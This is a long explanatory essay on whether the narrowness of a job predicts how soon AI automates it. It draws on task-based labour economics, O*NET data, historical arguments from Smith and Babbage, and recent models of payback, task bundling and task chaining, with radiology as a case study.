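# Does the narrowness of a job predict how soon AI automates it?

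## What it means for a job to be narrow, and for AI to automate it first

Economists and forecasters who try to predict which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will take over often assume that it will automate jobs made up of a few repeated tasks before jobs that combine many different ones. On this view, a warehouse packer would be replaced sooner than a management consultant, because a machine that can do one task can replace someone who does only that task, but not someone who has a dozen other duties.

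Recent AI fits the rule badly in one respect. Most of the current concern is about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then draft, translate, calculate and write software. People in broad desk jobs spend much of their time on these tasks, but many narrow jobs consist of handling objects, and machines still do much of that poorly. So the rule may be wrong, or it may hold only for some kinds of narrowness or automation. Both "narrow" and "automated first" have at least three meanings.

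### Jobs as sets of tasks

Labour economists describe an occupation (a class of similar jobs, such as "heavy-truck driver") as a set of tasks. In a review of attempts to predict automation, the research organisation Epoch AI uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as moving an object or resolving a discrepancy. Tasks are a better unit than whole occupations because technology often changes what people do without removing the occupation. Epoch AI points out that secretaries and software engineers still exist but now do very different things from their predecessors.

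The most widely used list of tasks is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks and skills each requires. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how to measure AI's reach into work.

Here, automation means that a machine does a task without a person working alongside it, and augmentation means that a person does the task with a machine's help. In a review of economic models of tasks, Restrepo and co-authors (2025) distinguish the two because they affect the demand for workers differently. Augmentation makes people more productive at what they already do, while automation shifts the task to capital, which to economists means machines and software.

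The distinction between automation and augmentation applies to single tasks, and it can flip for the whole job. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, describes a project manager who leaves time sheets and logistics to AI and spends the hours saved on better ideas, so automating those tasks augments the manager.

### Three things "automated first" can mean

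A forecaster may mean that AI will be *able* to do the work of one job before it can do the work of another. Researchers estimate this with exposure ratings. In a much-cited version from 2023, which Imas discusses, a task counts as exposed if a language model, or a system built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. A high rating therefore means that AI could help a lot with the task, not that anyone uses it for that, let alone that the worker will lose the job.

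People still misread these ratings. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations based on a language model's quick scores of how digital each job is. People shared it as a forecast of job losses, although his site carried a warning against reading it that way.

Firms may not use AI for work it can do. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that exposure ratings capture only whether automation is feasible. The ratings leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens. Cost alone can mean that two equally feasible tasks are automated years apart, since one may need heavy investment at the start and more every year, while the other needs almost none.

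Displacement is a fall in an occupation's employment because machines do its work. Whether the use of AI leads to displacement depends on how easily the machine substitutes for the person and on how customers respond. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast a self-checkout machine, which can replace a cashier, with an autopilot, which makes a pilot more valuable. If automation lowers prices and customers then buy much more, employment can rise.

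Long-haul trucking ranks differently on capability, use and displacement. It ranks high on capability, at least on some roads. Imas reports that Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics, two developers of driverless trucks, already have commercial deployments on constrained routes. Trucking ranks lower on use, since human drivers still cover the rest of the network, and very low on displacement so far. O\*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers employed in 2024 and an official projection of 3 to 4 per cent growth by 2034, about the average for all occupations, though the projection may turn out to be wrong. Calling truck driving "among the first to go" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which of the three rankings is meant.

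### Three things "narrow" can mean

Task breadth is how many different tasks a job combines and how evenly working time spreads over them. A narrow job has low breadth. Counting tasks is not a very good way to measure breadth, though it is the obvious one.

O\*NET OnLine's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* lists 29 tasks, 21 of them core and 8 supplemental. Drivers check load documents, couple trailers, keep logs of their hours, change tyres at the roadside and sometimes feed livestock. Hauling the freight is only one of the tasks. STIG Viewer's *Air Traffic Controllers*, a copy of the same government list, has 23 tasks, so by task count the trucker has the broader job. The count also depends on how finely the list's writer divides the work, since making a pin could be listed as one task or as eighteen.

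Task concentration is the share of working time spent on a job's few largest tasks. A job can be narrow by this measure even if it has a long list of tasks. A long-haul driver has many tasks but spends most of the day moving the truck safely from one point to another, while other people often do the loading and the logistics.

The share of a job that is exposed to AI can be very different when tasks are weighted by time instead of counted. For actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) labels 37% of tasks as highly exposed to AI but estimates that those tasks fill 89% of their time. For massage therapists, weighting by time lowers the exposed share.

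Importance ratings do not measure how much of a worker's time each task takes. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions that programmers write for AI agents, weights each task by the importance that O\*NET's survey respondents give it. This is sensible for finding the tasks central to an occupation. But for truck drivers, the same survey rates checking load documents at 91 and driving the truck at 87. A driver who skips the paperwork may get into serious trouble, but the paperwork does not take up most of the day.

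Situational variety is the number of different circumstances in which a worker has to do a single task. Neither count nor concentration measures it. The trucker and a data-entry clerk, who copies records from forms into a computer, both spend most of their time on one task. The clerk does it at the same desk, with the same keys and much the same forms, while 76% of the heavy-truck drivers in O\*NET's survey work outdoors in all weather every day. Of those surveyed drivers, 56% say that a mistake they could not easily correct would usually have extremely serious results.

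A machine that takes over the clerk's task needs to handle a fairly short list of cases, while one that takes over the driver's has to cope with ice, roadworks and other people's driving nearly every time. Both jobs fit the rule's description of "a few repeated tasks", although the driver's is far harder to automate.

### Narrow is not the same as routine, low-skilled or physical

Some narrow jobs are dull, badly paid manual work, but a job can be narrow without being any of those things.

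In this literature, a task is routine if people can accomplish it by following explicit rules. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace workers in such tasks and complement them in solving unfamiliar problems and in complex communication. Narrowness describes a whole job, so a broad job can be full of routine tasks. An office clerk who files letters, books rooms, orders stationery and stamps invoices, for example, does many things, each of them by rule. A data-entry clerk's job is both narrow and routine, and O\*NET uses key entry as its example when it asks workers how much repetitive physical activity matters in their jobs.

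A narrow job can be well paid, slow to learn and not very physical, as air traffic control shows. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Air Traffic Controllers*, lists six typical duties, most of which involve keeping aircraft a safe distance apart and moving them along. By that description the job is narrow. Its median wage was $144,580 in May 2024, nearly three times the median for all US workers, and new controllers typically spend more than a year training on the job after they leave the academy. Most controllers sit in semi-dark rooms and watch points of light on a radar screen, so the work is hardly physical.

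It is harder to say whether a controller's job is routine. O\*NET OnLine's *Air Traffic Controllers* describes controllers as working "according to established procedures and policies", which can fix, for example, how far apart two aircraft must stay. But a controller usually handles several aircraft at once, in conditions that change often, and has to answer quickly when a pilot asks for a different altitude while other conversations are going on in the room. It is much less clear that anyone could write down in advance how to divide attention among these demands.

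General managers are at the other extreme. They make policy, run daily operations and plan the use of materials and staff. West Virginia University's careers page *General and Operations Managers* describes their duties as "too diverse and general in nature" to belong to any one area of management. The job is broad on any of the three measures, but a good part of it is reading, writing and planning, which language models do well. Breadth may protect the job as a whole from automation without protecting many of its tasks.

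Both the rule about narrow jobs and the older theory about routine tasks would explain a fall in the number of data-entry clerks, so such a fall would not show which is right. Occupations for which the two make different predictions are more informative. Examples are controllers, whose narrow job requires constant judgement, and office clerks, who do a broad range of tasks without needing much of it.

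### From the pin factory to AI

Adam Smith linked narrow work to machines in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He described a trade that split pin-making into about eighteen operations. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, and a third cut it. Ten men working this way could make more than 48,000 pins in a day, while each working alone could not have made twenty. Smith gave three reasons for the difference: workers grew more dexterous, they lost no time switching between kinds of work, and the division of labor led to the invention of machines.

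The third reason is a precursor of the modern rule. Smith thought that people who spend their whole day on one simple operation are likely to find an easier way of doing it. His example is a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy noticed that a string tied from the valve to another part of the machine would do the work unaided, and went off to play. Smith tells this as a story about ingenuity, but the boy's job also had only one task, so nothing remained of it once the string did that task.

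Smith suggested that the breadth of farm work was perhaps why productivity in agriculture did not always keep pace with manufacturing. The same person often ploughed, harrowed, sowed and reaped, because each task was seasonal and none could fill a whole year.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines, developed the argument in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He reasoned that once a workshop has reduced each process to the use of one simple tool, an engineer can make a machine by joining the tools and driving them from a single source of power. He gave the example of an American device that drew, cut, pointed and headed pins, the same operations that Smith's workers had divided among themselves.

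Babbage applied the point to mental work too. After the Revolution, the French government commissioned a huge set of mathematical tables and put Gaspard de Prony in charge. Prony read Smith's chapter and decided to manufacture logarithms the way factories made pins. A handful of eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Babbage expected a calculating engine to replace the last group. A machine could take over their work because Prony had made it both narrow and routine.

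Babbage also saw that a machine's success does not determine whether employment rises or falls. In *On the Effect of Machinery in Reducing the Demand for Labour*, he observed that no one would use a machine unless it reduced the labour in each article, but that its owner will then undercut competitors to sell more, forcing them to adopt the machine too. Each pin takes less labour, but the trade sells more pins, so the number of pin-makers depends on which change is larger.

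Smith and Babbage were mainly concerned with capability, since people find simple operations easiest to turn into machinery. Imas and a co-author defend the present form of the rule, which is that jobs with few tasks are most at risk from AI because firms have the most to gain from automating them. This version puts truck drivers and warehouse workers at greater risk than consultants. It is a claim about what firms will pay for, and it could be true even where the narrow job is harder for a machine to do.

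## Why firms might automate jobs with few tasks first

Imas and Soumitra Shukla published that defence of the rule on 23 March 2026 in *Ghosts of Electricity*, Imas's newsletter. They call the number of tasks in a job its "dimensionality" and think a low number puts a worker at risk in two ways. One is the rule's starting point, that a machine doing a single task can eliminate a one-task job but not a job with twenty tasks.

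The other reason is that a firm gains most from automating the last remaining task in a job. Bringing AI into a working organisation is expensive, since the firm has to buy the software, train people to use it and connect it to its other systems. Imas and Shukla suppose that this costs $10 million for a single task. If machines already do everything else in the job, spending the $10 million saves the firm the whole wage. If nineteen other tasks remain, the firm spends the same amount and still needs the worker. A firm that is one task away from saving the wage therefore has far more reason to invest, and it may work hard to finish a technology that is nearly ready. Imas and Shukla conclude that a job with few tasks can be at risk even though nobody yet uses AI for it.

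### What the firm saves

The difference can be large. Suppose a firm employs 500 people at $60,000 a year each, for a total of $30 million a year. A $10 million system that did all their work would pay for itself in four months. If the system did only one of their twenty tasks, and each task took the same amount of time, it would free hours worth $1.5 million a year and take almost seven years to pay for itself.

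The firm can save at most $1.5 million, and to save even that much it has to cut 25 posts and spread their remaining work over the other 475 workers. If it cannot rearrange the work like that, it keeps all 500 on full pay with two free hours a week each, and its wage bill does not fall.

Most of the gap between $30 million and $1.5 million comes from the difference in total paid hours spent on the task across the firm, and breadth contributes only indirectly, by affecting those hours. A much larger firm, with 10,000 employees on the same pay who each spend a twentieth of the week on the task, could also save up to $30 million a year by automating it, even though all its jobs are broad. Narrow jobs tend to offer large savings because each worker spends many hours on one task, but automating a task that takes a little of everyone's time can save just as much.

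The extra reward for automating the last task rests on a stronger assumption, that the firm could not cut staff as it automated the earlier tasks. Suppose machines already do nineteen of the twenty tasks. If the firm could cut staff along the way, it now employs only 25 people for this work, and automating the last task saves $1.5 million, the same as automating the first. If it had to keep all 500 because each of them was needed for the remaining task, automating that task saves the full $30 million. Imas and Shukla's argument depends on firms being close to the second case. A small company with a single bookkeeper probably is, since it cannot employ a twentieth of a person, but a bank with 500 clerks may not be.

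Imas and Shukla also point to evidence that firms automate more when labour becomes more expensive. This supports the general claim that incentives affect automation, but it doesn't show whether the number of tasks in a job affects those incentives much.

### Why help can reach broad jobs first

In many jobs, the value of one task depends on how well the worker does the others, so the firm can't just add up the values of separate tasks, as the arithmetic so far has done. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* even though so much else on board worked. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, January 2026) applies the theory to machines that take over parts of a job.

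In their model a job has n tasks, and its output is the product of the qualities of all of them:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Output is the product of the qualities of the job's n tasks, so if any one quality is zero, output is zero. The worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Since the tasks are alike, the worker does best by dividing the time equally. If each task then has quality q, output is qⁿ.

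Now the firm automates k of the tasks with machines of quality θ. The worker has the same hours for only n − k tasks, so each gets n/(n − k) times as much time as before, and its quality rises in the same proportion. Output goes up if

θᵏ × (q × n/(n − k))^(n − k) > qⁿ

Dividing both sides by qⁿ and taking the k-th root gives the lowest machine quality, relative to the worker's old quality, at which automation raises output:

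θ/q > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

Ignoring what the machine costs to rent, the break-even value for automating one task of two is 0.50, meaning that a machine half as good as the worker is good enough. The worker used to spend twenty hours a week on each task and now spends all forty on the other one, doing it twice as well. For one task of twenty, the break-even value is about 0.38. The worker gains only about six minutes a week for each of the other nineteen tasks, or about 5 per cent more time, but the nineteen improvements multiply to a factor of 2.65. Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus".

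The break-even value rises as machines take over more of the job. Automating ten of the twenty tasks together requires a relative quality of 0.50, and automating nineteen requires 0.85.

The same model also gives a value for the last task. By then the worker spends the whole week on that task and, by assumption, does it n times as well as at the start, so automating it raises output only if the machine does it even better. The table gives both values, with the worker's original quality set at 1.

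| Tasks in the job | Quality at which automating the first task raises output | Quality at which automating the last task raises output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 20 |

Having more tasks therefore makes a job easier for a machine to help with but harder for it to replace. A mediocre machine is already useful to someone with twenty tasks, but it is no use in a one-task job until it matches the worker. Replacing the worker takes a far better machine in the twenty-task job than in the one-task job.

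The exact numbers are unreliable, because nobody does a task twenty times as well by spending twenty times as long on it, and a firm that saves a salary will often accept somewhat worse work. But the ordering stays the same if quality grows only with the square root of time. The value for the first task is then 0.71 in a two-task job and 0.61 in a twenty-task job, and the value for the last task is 1.4 in the two-task job and 4.5 in the twenty-task job.

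A bigger problem is that the formula implies gains that are hard to believe of any real job. If a machine matches the worker at one task of twenty, output rises to 2.65 times its old level, even though the task took only two hours a week. One can rescale output so that doing every task 5 per cent better makes the product 5 per cent better. The break-even values in the table stay the same, but the gain from that machine shrinks to about 5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for an equally good machine in a two-task job. On this version, even a poor machine can help a worker in a broad job, but the firm will not pay much for it. Early automation in broad jobs should then come from tools that are cheap to buy and easy to set up, and a $10 million system for one task would still be a bad investment.

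In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans gives the example of a lawyer who can think harder about strategy once software reviews the documents. Gans and Goldfarb infer that the usual exposure indices, which add up the risks to separate tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

### Why adoption can be sudden

If most of the saving comes with the last task, a firm might do little for years and then replace a whole group of workers at once. In a comment below Imas and Shukla's essay, a reader argues that the firm need not pay to automate the first nineteen tasks itself. It can wait until other companies have automated them, and by then the broad job has in effect become a narrow one. The workers become more and more valuable until the firm suddenly no longer needs them. People in broad jobs would then stay employed longer but have less warning before they were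 replaced.

Gans and Goldfarb find that automation may also come suddenly because firms may adopt several tools at once, even when machines improve smoothly. In another invented example, a job has four equal tasks and an output of 1, and machines match the worker's old quality. By the original formula, automating one task raises output to 2.37, a gain of 1.37, and automating a second raises it to 4, a further gain of 1.63. If the rent on each machine equals the value of 1.45 units of output, one machine loses money but two together make a profit. As the rent falls, the firm therefore goes straight from no machines to two. However, this result depends on the strong compounding that made the earlier gains so implausible. With output rescaled as before, the first machine adds more than the second, so the firm has no reason to rent them as a pair.

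Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) give a more practical reason in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, which models work as steps in a fixed order. A person has to check what AI produces, but if AI does several steps in a row, only the last result needs checking. Each added step saves a check but makes an error more likely. Suppose AI gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then completes three steps without an error only 34 per cent of the time, and a firm will probably want a person to check in between. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time, and the firm may let it do all three before anyone checks. Demirer and colleagues show that improvements in AI can therefore make very little difference until they pass some threshold, when a firm hands over several steps together.

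None of this requires AI to advance in leaps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such leaps in more than 6,000 text-based tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Performance improved steadily across many kinds of work. So if whole jobs are automated suddenly, at least in office work, the cause is more likely to be how firms make decisions than a jump in what AI can do.

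In the model in *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021), machines that can do only some parts of a complex task make the remaining human work scarcer and better paid. Once they can do every part, the effect reverses and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Growiec uses photography as an example. Kodak automated gradually and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while fifteen people founded Instagram, which delivers pictures without any human work in between. The comparison is loose, since Instagram never made cameras or film, but it shows how different the last step can be from those before it. Gans is less sure when wages would fall. When full automation becomes a credible threat, the worker's contribution may still be growing in value while the firm's alternative to employing the worker also improves, so wages could rise or fall even before the machine arrives.

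### How demand decides employment

Workers who become more productive can still lose their jobs. Imas and Shukla imagine a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day, until better tools let each of them make ten. If customers want no more calculators even at a lower price, one worker can make them all and the firm dismisses the other nine. If the lower price attracts enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

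Economists measure how customers respond to price changes by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose AI doubles what each worker produces, labour is the firm's only cost, and the firm halves its price to pass on the whole saving. The firm then needs more workers if the elasticity is above 1 and fewer if it is below 1. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, sales grow to 2.8 times their old level and the firm needs 41 per cent more workers. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, sales grow by 41 per cent and it needs 29 per cent fewer.

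Babbage had already seen that cheaper goods can create work as well as destroy it. Whether this can save a given job depends partly on how many tasks it has, because extra sales create extra work only for people who still do part of making each unit. If a machine takes over a one-task job, the firm can sell ten times as much without employing anyone in that occupation. Employment in a broad job can rise or fall if people still do some of its tasks.

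The more of the job machines do, the more demand has to grow. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans replies that the result for lawyers might just as well be less legal work and fewer jobs. If each case takes a tenth of the time it used to, a law firm needs ten times as many cases to keep everyone busy, unless its lawyers spend the freed hours doing each case better. The focus mechanism makes that plausible if clients will pay for the improvement.

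### What a general model changes

Imas and Shukla's argument is about which jobs firms want to automate. Narrow jobs may also be easier to automate, since a machine that replaces a worker entirely has to do every task in the job. Suppose AI has a 0.9 probability of being able to do any given task, regardless of whether it can do the others. The probability that it can do every task in a three-task job is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. For a twenty-task job it is 0.12, even though AI can do eighteen of the twenty tasks on average.

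This advantage shrinks as AI improves. If AI has a 0.99 chance of being able to do each task, the chance that it can do all of them is 0.97 for the narrow job and 0.82 for the broad one. The advantage shrinks even faster if tasks succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a single general model can do either all the tasks or none of them, so with the original figure of 0.9, both jobs have the same 0.9 chance. If this case and full independence are equally likely, the chances are 0.81 for the narrow job and 0.51 for the broad one.

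Tests of language models suggest that their abilities on different tasks are partly correlated. Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models, where a correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in exactly the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds, so a model that is better at one sort of problem is usually better at others. Some of this agreement reflects when the models were released, since, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart will differ on almost any task. In a separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that a single factor for general ability accounts for about half the variation in scores. Abilities on different tasks are therefore far from independent, but a model could easily manage most of a job and fail at the rest.

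Correlated rankings are also limited evidence, because they show only that models which do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. Every model could still fail the same hard task. These benchmarks, like the tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, also involve work on a computer, so they are no reason to expect that a model that learns to write an office manager's reports will also learn to move the furniture.

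General models also change the payback calculation. If the $10 million system covers all twenty tasks of the broad job, it saves the same $30 million as in the narrow job and pays for itself in the same four months. Suppose instead that it covers only one task, but a software company builds it once and divides the cost among 100 such firms. Each firm pays $100,000 to save up to $1.5 million a year, and gets its money back in under a month. When development costs that little per firm, a task can be worth automating even if it takes up only a small part of each worker's day.

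Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how much difference such sharing makes. They modelled 420 visual classification tasks, drawn from 263 occupations, that computer-vision systems can in principle do. If every firm has to develop its own system, automation, whether partial or full, is worthwhile for only 10.8 per cent of the pay for these tasks, and full automation for 2.4 per cent. If the whole US economy shares one system for each task, the figures are 99.6 and 95.8 per cent. Li and colleagues treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, but even if only groups of similar industries share systems, partial or full automation is worthwhile for 96.7 per cent of the pay.

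Li and colleagues list eight visual tasks for airport security screeners, such as inspecting X-ray images and spotting suspicious bags, none of which takes much more than 4 per cent of a screener's time. A single firm would seldom save enough on one of these tasks to justify a system for it. If firms across an industry group share the cost, nearly all of the tasks become worth automating, and together they make up 24 per cent of the job. Zoologists spend 13 per cent of their time on two visual tasks, each of which takes more time than any of the screeners' tasks, yet less than half of that time is worth automating. The zoologists' tasks require telling apart more than 250 categories, whereas most of the screeners' tasks involve ten or fewer. When firms share the cost, the number of categories in a task seems to matter more than the time it takes.

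These results come from a cost model of one type of AI, and the tasks worth automating under that model account for less than 4 per cent of all US pay. But they suggest that the payback argument is strongest for machinery and software that a firm must commission for itself, and weaker for a general model that it can rent.

A firm that rents a model still has the other expenses in Imas and Shukla's $10 million. It has to connect the model to its own records, train its staff and decide who checks the results, and it may have to repeat much of this for every task. Suppose the model costs a firm only $100,000, but fitting it to each task costs $2 million. To save the same $30 million a year, the firm with the one-task job spends $2.1 million and recovers it in less than four weeks. The firm with the twenty-task job spends $40.1 million and takes sixteen months to recover it. Both investments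 are attractive, so cost would no longer prevent firms from automating the broad job, but they would still automate the narrow one first.

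## Why the links between tasks may matter more than their number

The cost of taking a task out of a job varies a lot in practice, although the payback calculations used the same cost for every task. An office can leave its stationery orders to a machine without disturbing anyone, but it cannot easily hand over half of a difficult conversation with a customer. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu think that the effect of AI on a job depends heavily on its separability, meaning how cheaply a firm can take a task out of the job and give it to someone or something else. If they are right, ranking jobs by their number of tasks can give the wrong order in which AI will automate them.

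### Helping a worker or taking over a task

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. The firm can keep the job whole and let the worker do one of the tasks with AI's help, or it can have AI do that task alone and pay a person only for the other.

The choice depends on how much time is lost and how many errors are made when work passes from one worker or machine to another. Suppose a job has two tasks, and each takes half an hour per case. If AI helps the worker do the first task in 15 minutes, the whole case takes 45 minutes. If AI does the first task alone, the worker needs 30 minutes for the second, plus time to find out what the AI did. If AI costs the same either way, the firm saves money by taking the first task out of the job when finding out takes less than 15 minutes, and does better to leave the job whole when it takes longer.

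Garicano and colleagues call a job a "weak bundle" if its tasks can be separated at low cost and a "strong bundle" if they cannot. In their example, both kinds of job have two tasks, so counting tasks would not distinguish them.

In a weak bundle, AI takes over a task and the job becomes narrower. Garicano and colleagues find that this reduces the demand for workers if product demand is inelastic enough. With a hand-off of three minutes, the case in the example takes 33 minutes of human work instead of 60, so the firm has to sell 82 per cent more to keep all its staff busy. In a strong bundle, the case takes 45 minutes, and the firm has to sell only 33 per cent more. A strong bundle still protects jobs only partially, because if sales do not grow, the firm needs 25 per cent fewer people, compared with 45 per cent fewer in the weak bundle.

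The two kinds of job also differ in pay. In a strong bundle, the worker still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays. In a weak one, the worker sells only the remaining tasks, which more people may be able to do. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, reports Garicano's view that the real threat to workers is therefore unbundling rather than automation. But pay can rise if the remaining tasks are the hard ones, as it did for the travel agents who stayed.

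In *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, Garicano compares two occupations that deal with company accounts. Bookkeeping clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, tasks that software can do separately. Accountants also fill in plenty of spreadsheets, but they apply tax law to a particular client, sign audits that banks rely on and carry the legal risk as well. Official projections to 2034 show the number of clerks falling by 6 per cent and the number of accountants and auditors rising by 5 per cent. The comparison fits Garicano's view, but it fits the rule about narrow jobs equally well, because the clerk's job is probably narrower.

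### What makes a job hard to divide

One of Garicano's three reasons why a job may be a strong bundle is unpredictable demand. A firm can send each task to the right worker or machine only if it knows in advance what the customer will need, but a routine call about a bug may reveal a much worse problem with the account. Wu spent time at a customer-service company in Hangzhou, China, that had been using a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed people to notice what customers left unsaid and to keep conversations from ending up on social media. A senior manager there said that taking routine tasks away from these people would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and require too much coordination. This is one manager's view, and switching may get easier if the AI passes on a good summary of the conversation, so that the human agent has less to catch up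 on.

Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. In Garicano's example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the clinical record interprets the scan better than one who sees only the image. If the hospital gives the conversation to someone else, the radiologist's interpretation gets worse, however good that person is at talking to patients.

Finally, responsibility may be impossible to divide, because it can be hard to tell who contributed what when several people or machines produce something together. If an accountant signs an audit that AI drafted and the audit is wrong, banks and regulators want someone to blame. That may preserve the occupation, but signing takes little time. One accountant may be able to answer for the work of many machines, so most accountants could still lose their jobs.

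### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The work looked easy to automate because the images are digital and much of the job is recognising patterns. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, published in Works in Progress, reports that US regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, and that a few products are allowed to operate without a doctor reading the image. Yet the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent in a decade. Garicano argues that this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, including talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases.

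An experiment with radiologists supports part of this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not help radiologists on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Radiologists did perform better when they had contextual information about the case, so what they learn elsewhere in the job can improve how they read an image. But the researchers supplied that context themselves, which suggests that a hospital could also pass it on to another doctor or to an AI.

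Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that, unless radiologists learn to use the predictions better, a hospital should usually assign each case to either a radiologist or AI, not both. That would divide the work by case rather than by task, so a hospital could need fewer radiologists even if no single task is easy to separate from the rest of the job.

The Chinese company iKang, which carries out health checks for employers, had separated reading scans from the rest of the work long before it used AI. Its radiologists read scans in local branches, and a general physician then combined their findings with the patient's other results. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, describe what happened when iKang had AI read every scan first. By the company's estimate, reading time fell by about half. Radiologists no longer had to be where the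 patient was, so iKang moved most of the work to 16 regional centres. It cut the number of radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year. Those who stayed tended to be more experienced. Some branches kept a radiologist on site to comply with local rules.

The contrast with the Mayo Clinic suggests that separability matters, since the occupation is the same and both employers had access to AI for reading scans, but the two cases do not show how much of the difference comes from the way tasks are linked and how much from demand. iKang's AI did not take over the reading, because a radiologist still looks through every full scan, which counts as help inside the job in the two-task model. With the number of images constant, halving the reading time would by itself have reduced 400 radiologists to 200, and pooling the work in larger centres may account for much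 of the remaining difference. At Mayo, the number of images may have grown fast enough to keep more radiologists busy.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, has a more basic objection. As far as Narayanan can tell, nobody has identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, so the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. He suggests that people find this idea plausible for other people's jobs because they do not know the details. If so, a list of tasks may be a poor guide to how easily the tasks can be separated, as well as to how broad the job is.

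### Chains of tasks

Links between tasks can also speed automation up. Demirer and colleagues use the word "chain" for a run of steps that AI does with a single human check at the end. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the middle three steps as a chain, after which the data scientist checks only the report. The second and third steps are fully automated because nobody checks their output, and the data scientist is left with three tasks instead of five.

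Whether this is worthwhile depends on which steps are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI and checking one attempt takes 6 minutes, but the attempt succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, so getting a good result takes an average of 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 minutes, which is slower than doing the step by hand.

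If the two easy steps are adjacent, one check covers both. AI gets both right 49 per cent of the time, so the average time is 6 ÷ 0.49 = 12.2 minutes, which is still less than the 16 minutes a person would need. If a hard step lies between them, a chain covering both easy steps would have to include it, and AI fails at that step too often. The firm then uses no AI, although the four steps are the same.

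In the February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research and prepares the slides and examples in one block before class, so AI can do these tasks together. A tutor does similar tasks in between asking a student questions, and gains less from handing them to AI.

Chaining can even lead a firm to automate a step that people do better, so AI's weakness at a step does not always protect the worker who does it. In another example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes. AI is reliable at the first and third but succeeds at the second only 30 per cent of the time. If a person does the first two and AI does the third, the work takes 35.4 minutes of human time on average. If AI attempts all three and a person checks the end result, it takes 15.6 minutes, mainly because nobody has to spend 25 minutes on the first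 step.

This result depends on the optimistic assumption that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step. A manager who has to trace a wrong figure in a report back through the analysis to the data may need far longer.

### Do people use AI more where suitable tasks sit together?

Demirer and colleagues tested this in February on 872 occupations from O\*NET. They used exposure ratings by human annotators to identify which tasks suit AI, and Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to identify which tasks people already do with AI. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

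They then measured how scattered the exposed tasks are. The index for a job with five tasks is 1 if none of them is exposed. If two adjacent tasks are exposed, AI could do both as one chain, which leaves four units of work and an index of 4/5. If the two exposed tasks are not adjacent, the index stays at 1.

Sales engineers, history teachers and fire crew supervisors each have 25 tasks on the list, and 32 per cent of each occupation's tasks are exposed. Counting all tasks, or only the exposed ones, would therefore rank the three occupations equally. But people use Claude for a larger share of an occupation's tasks when its exposed tasks cluster more closely.

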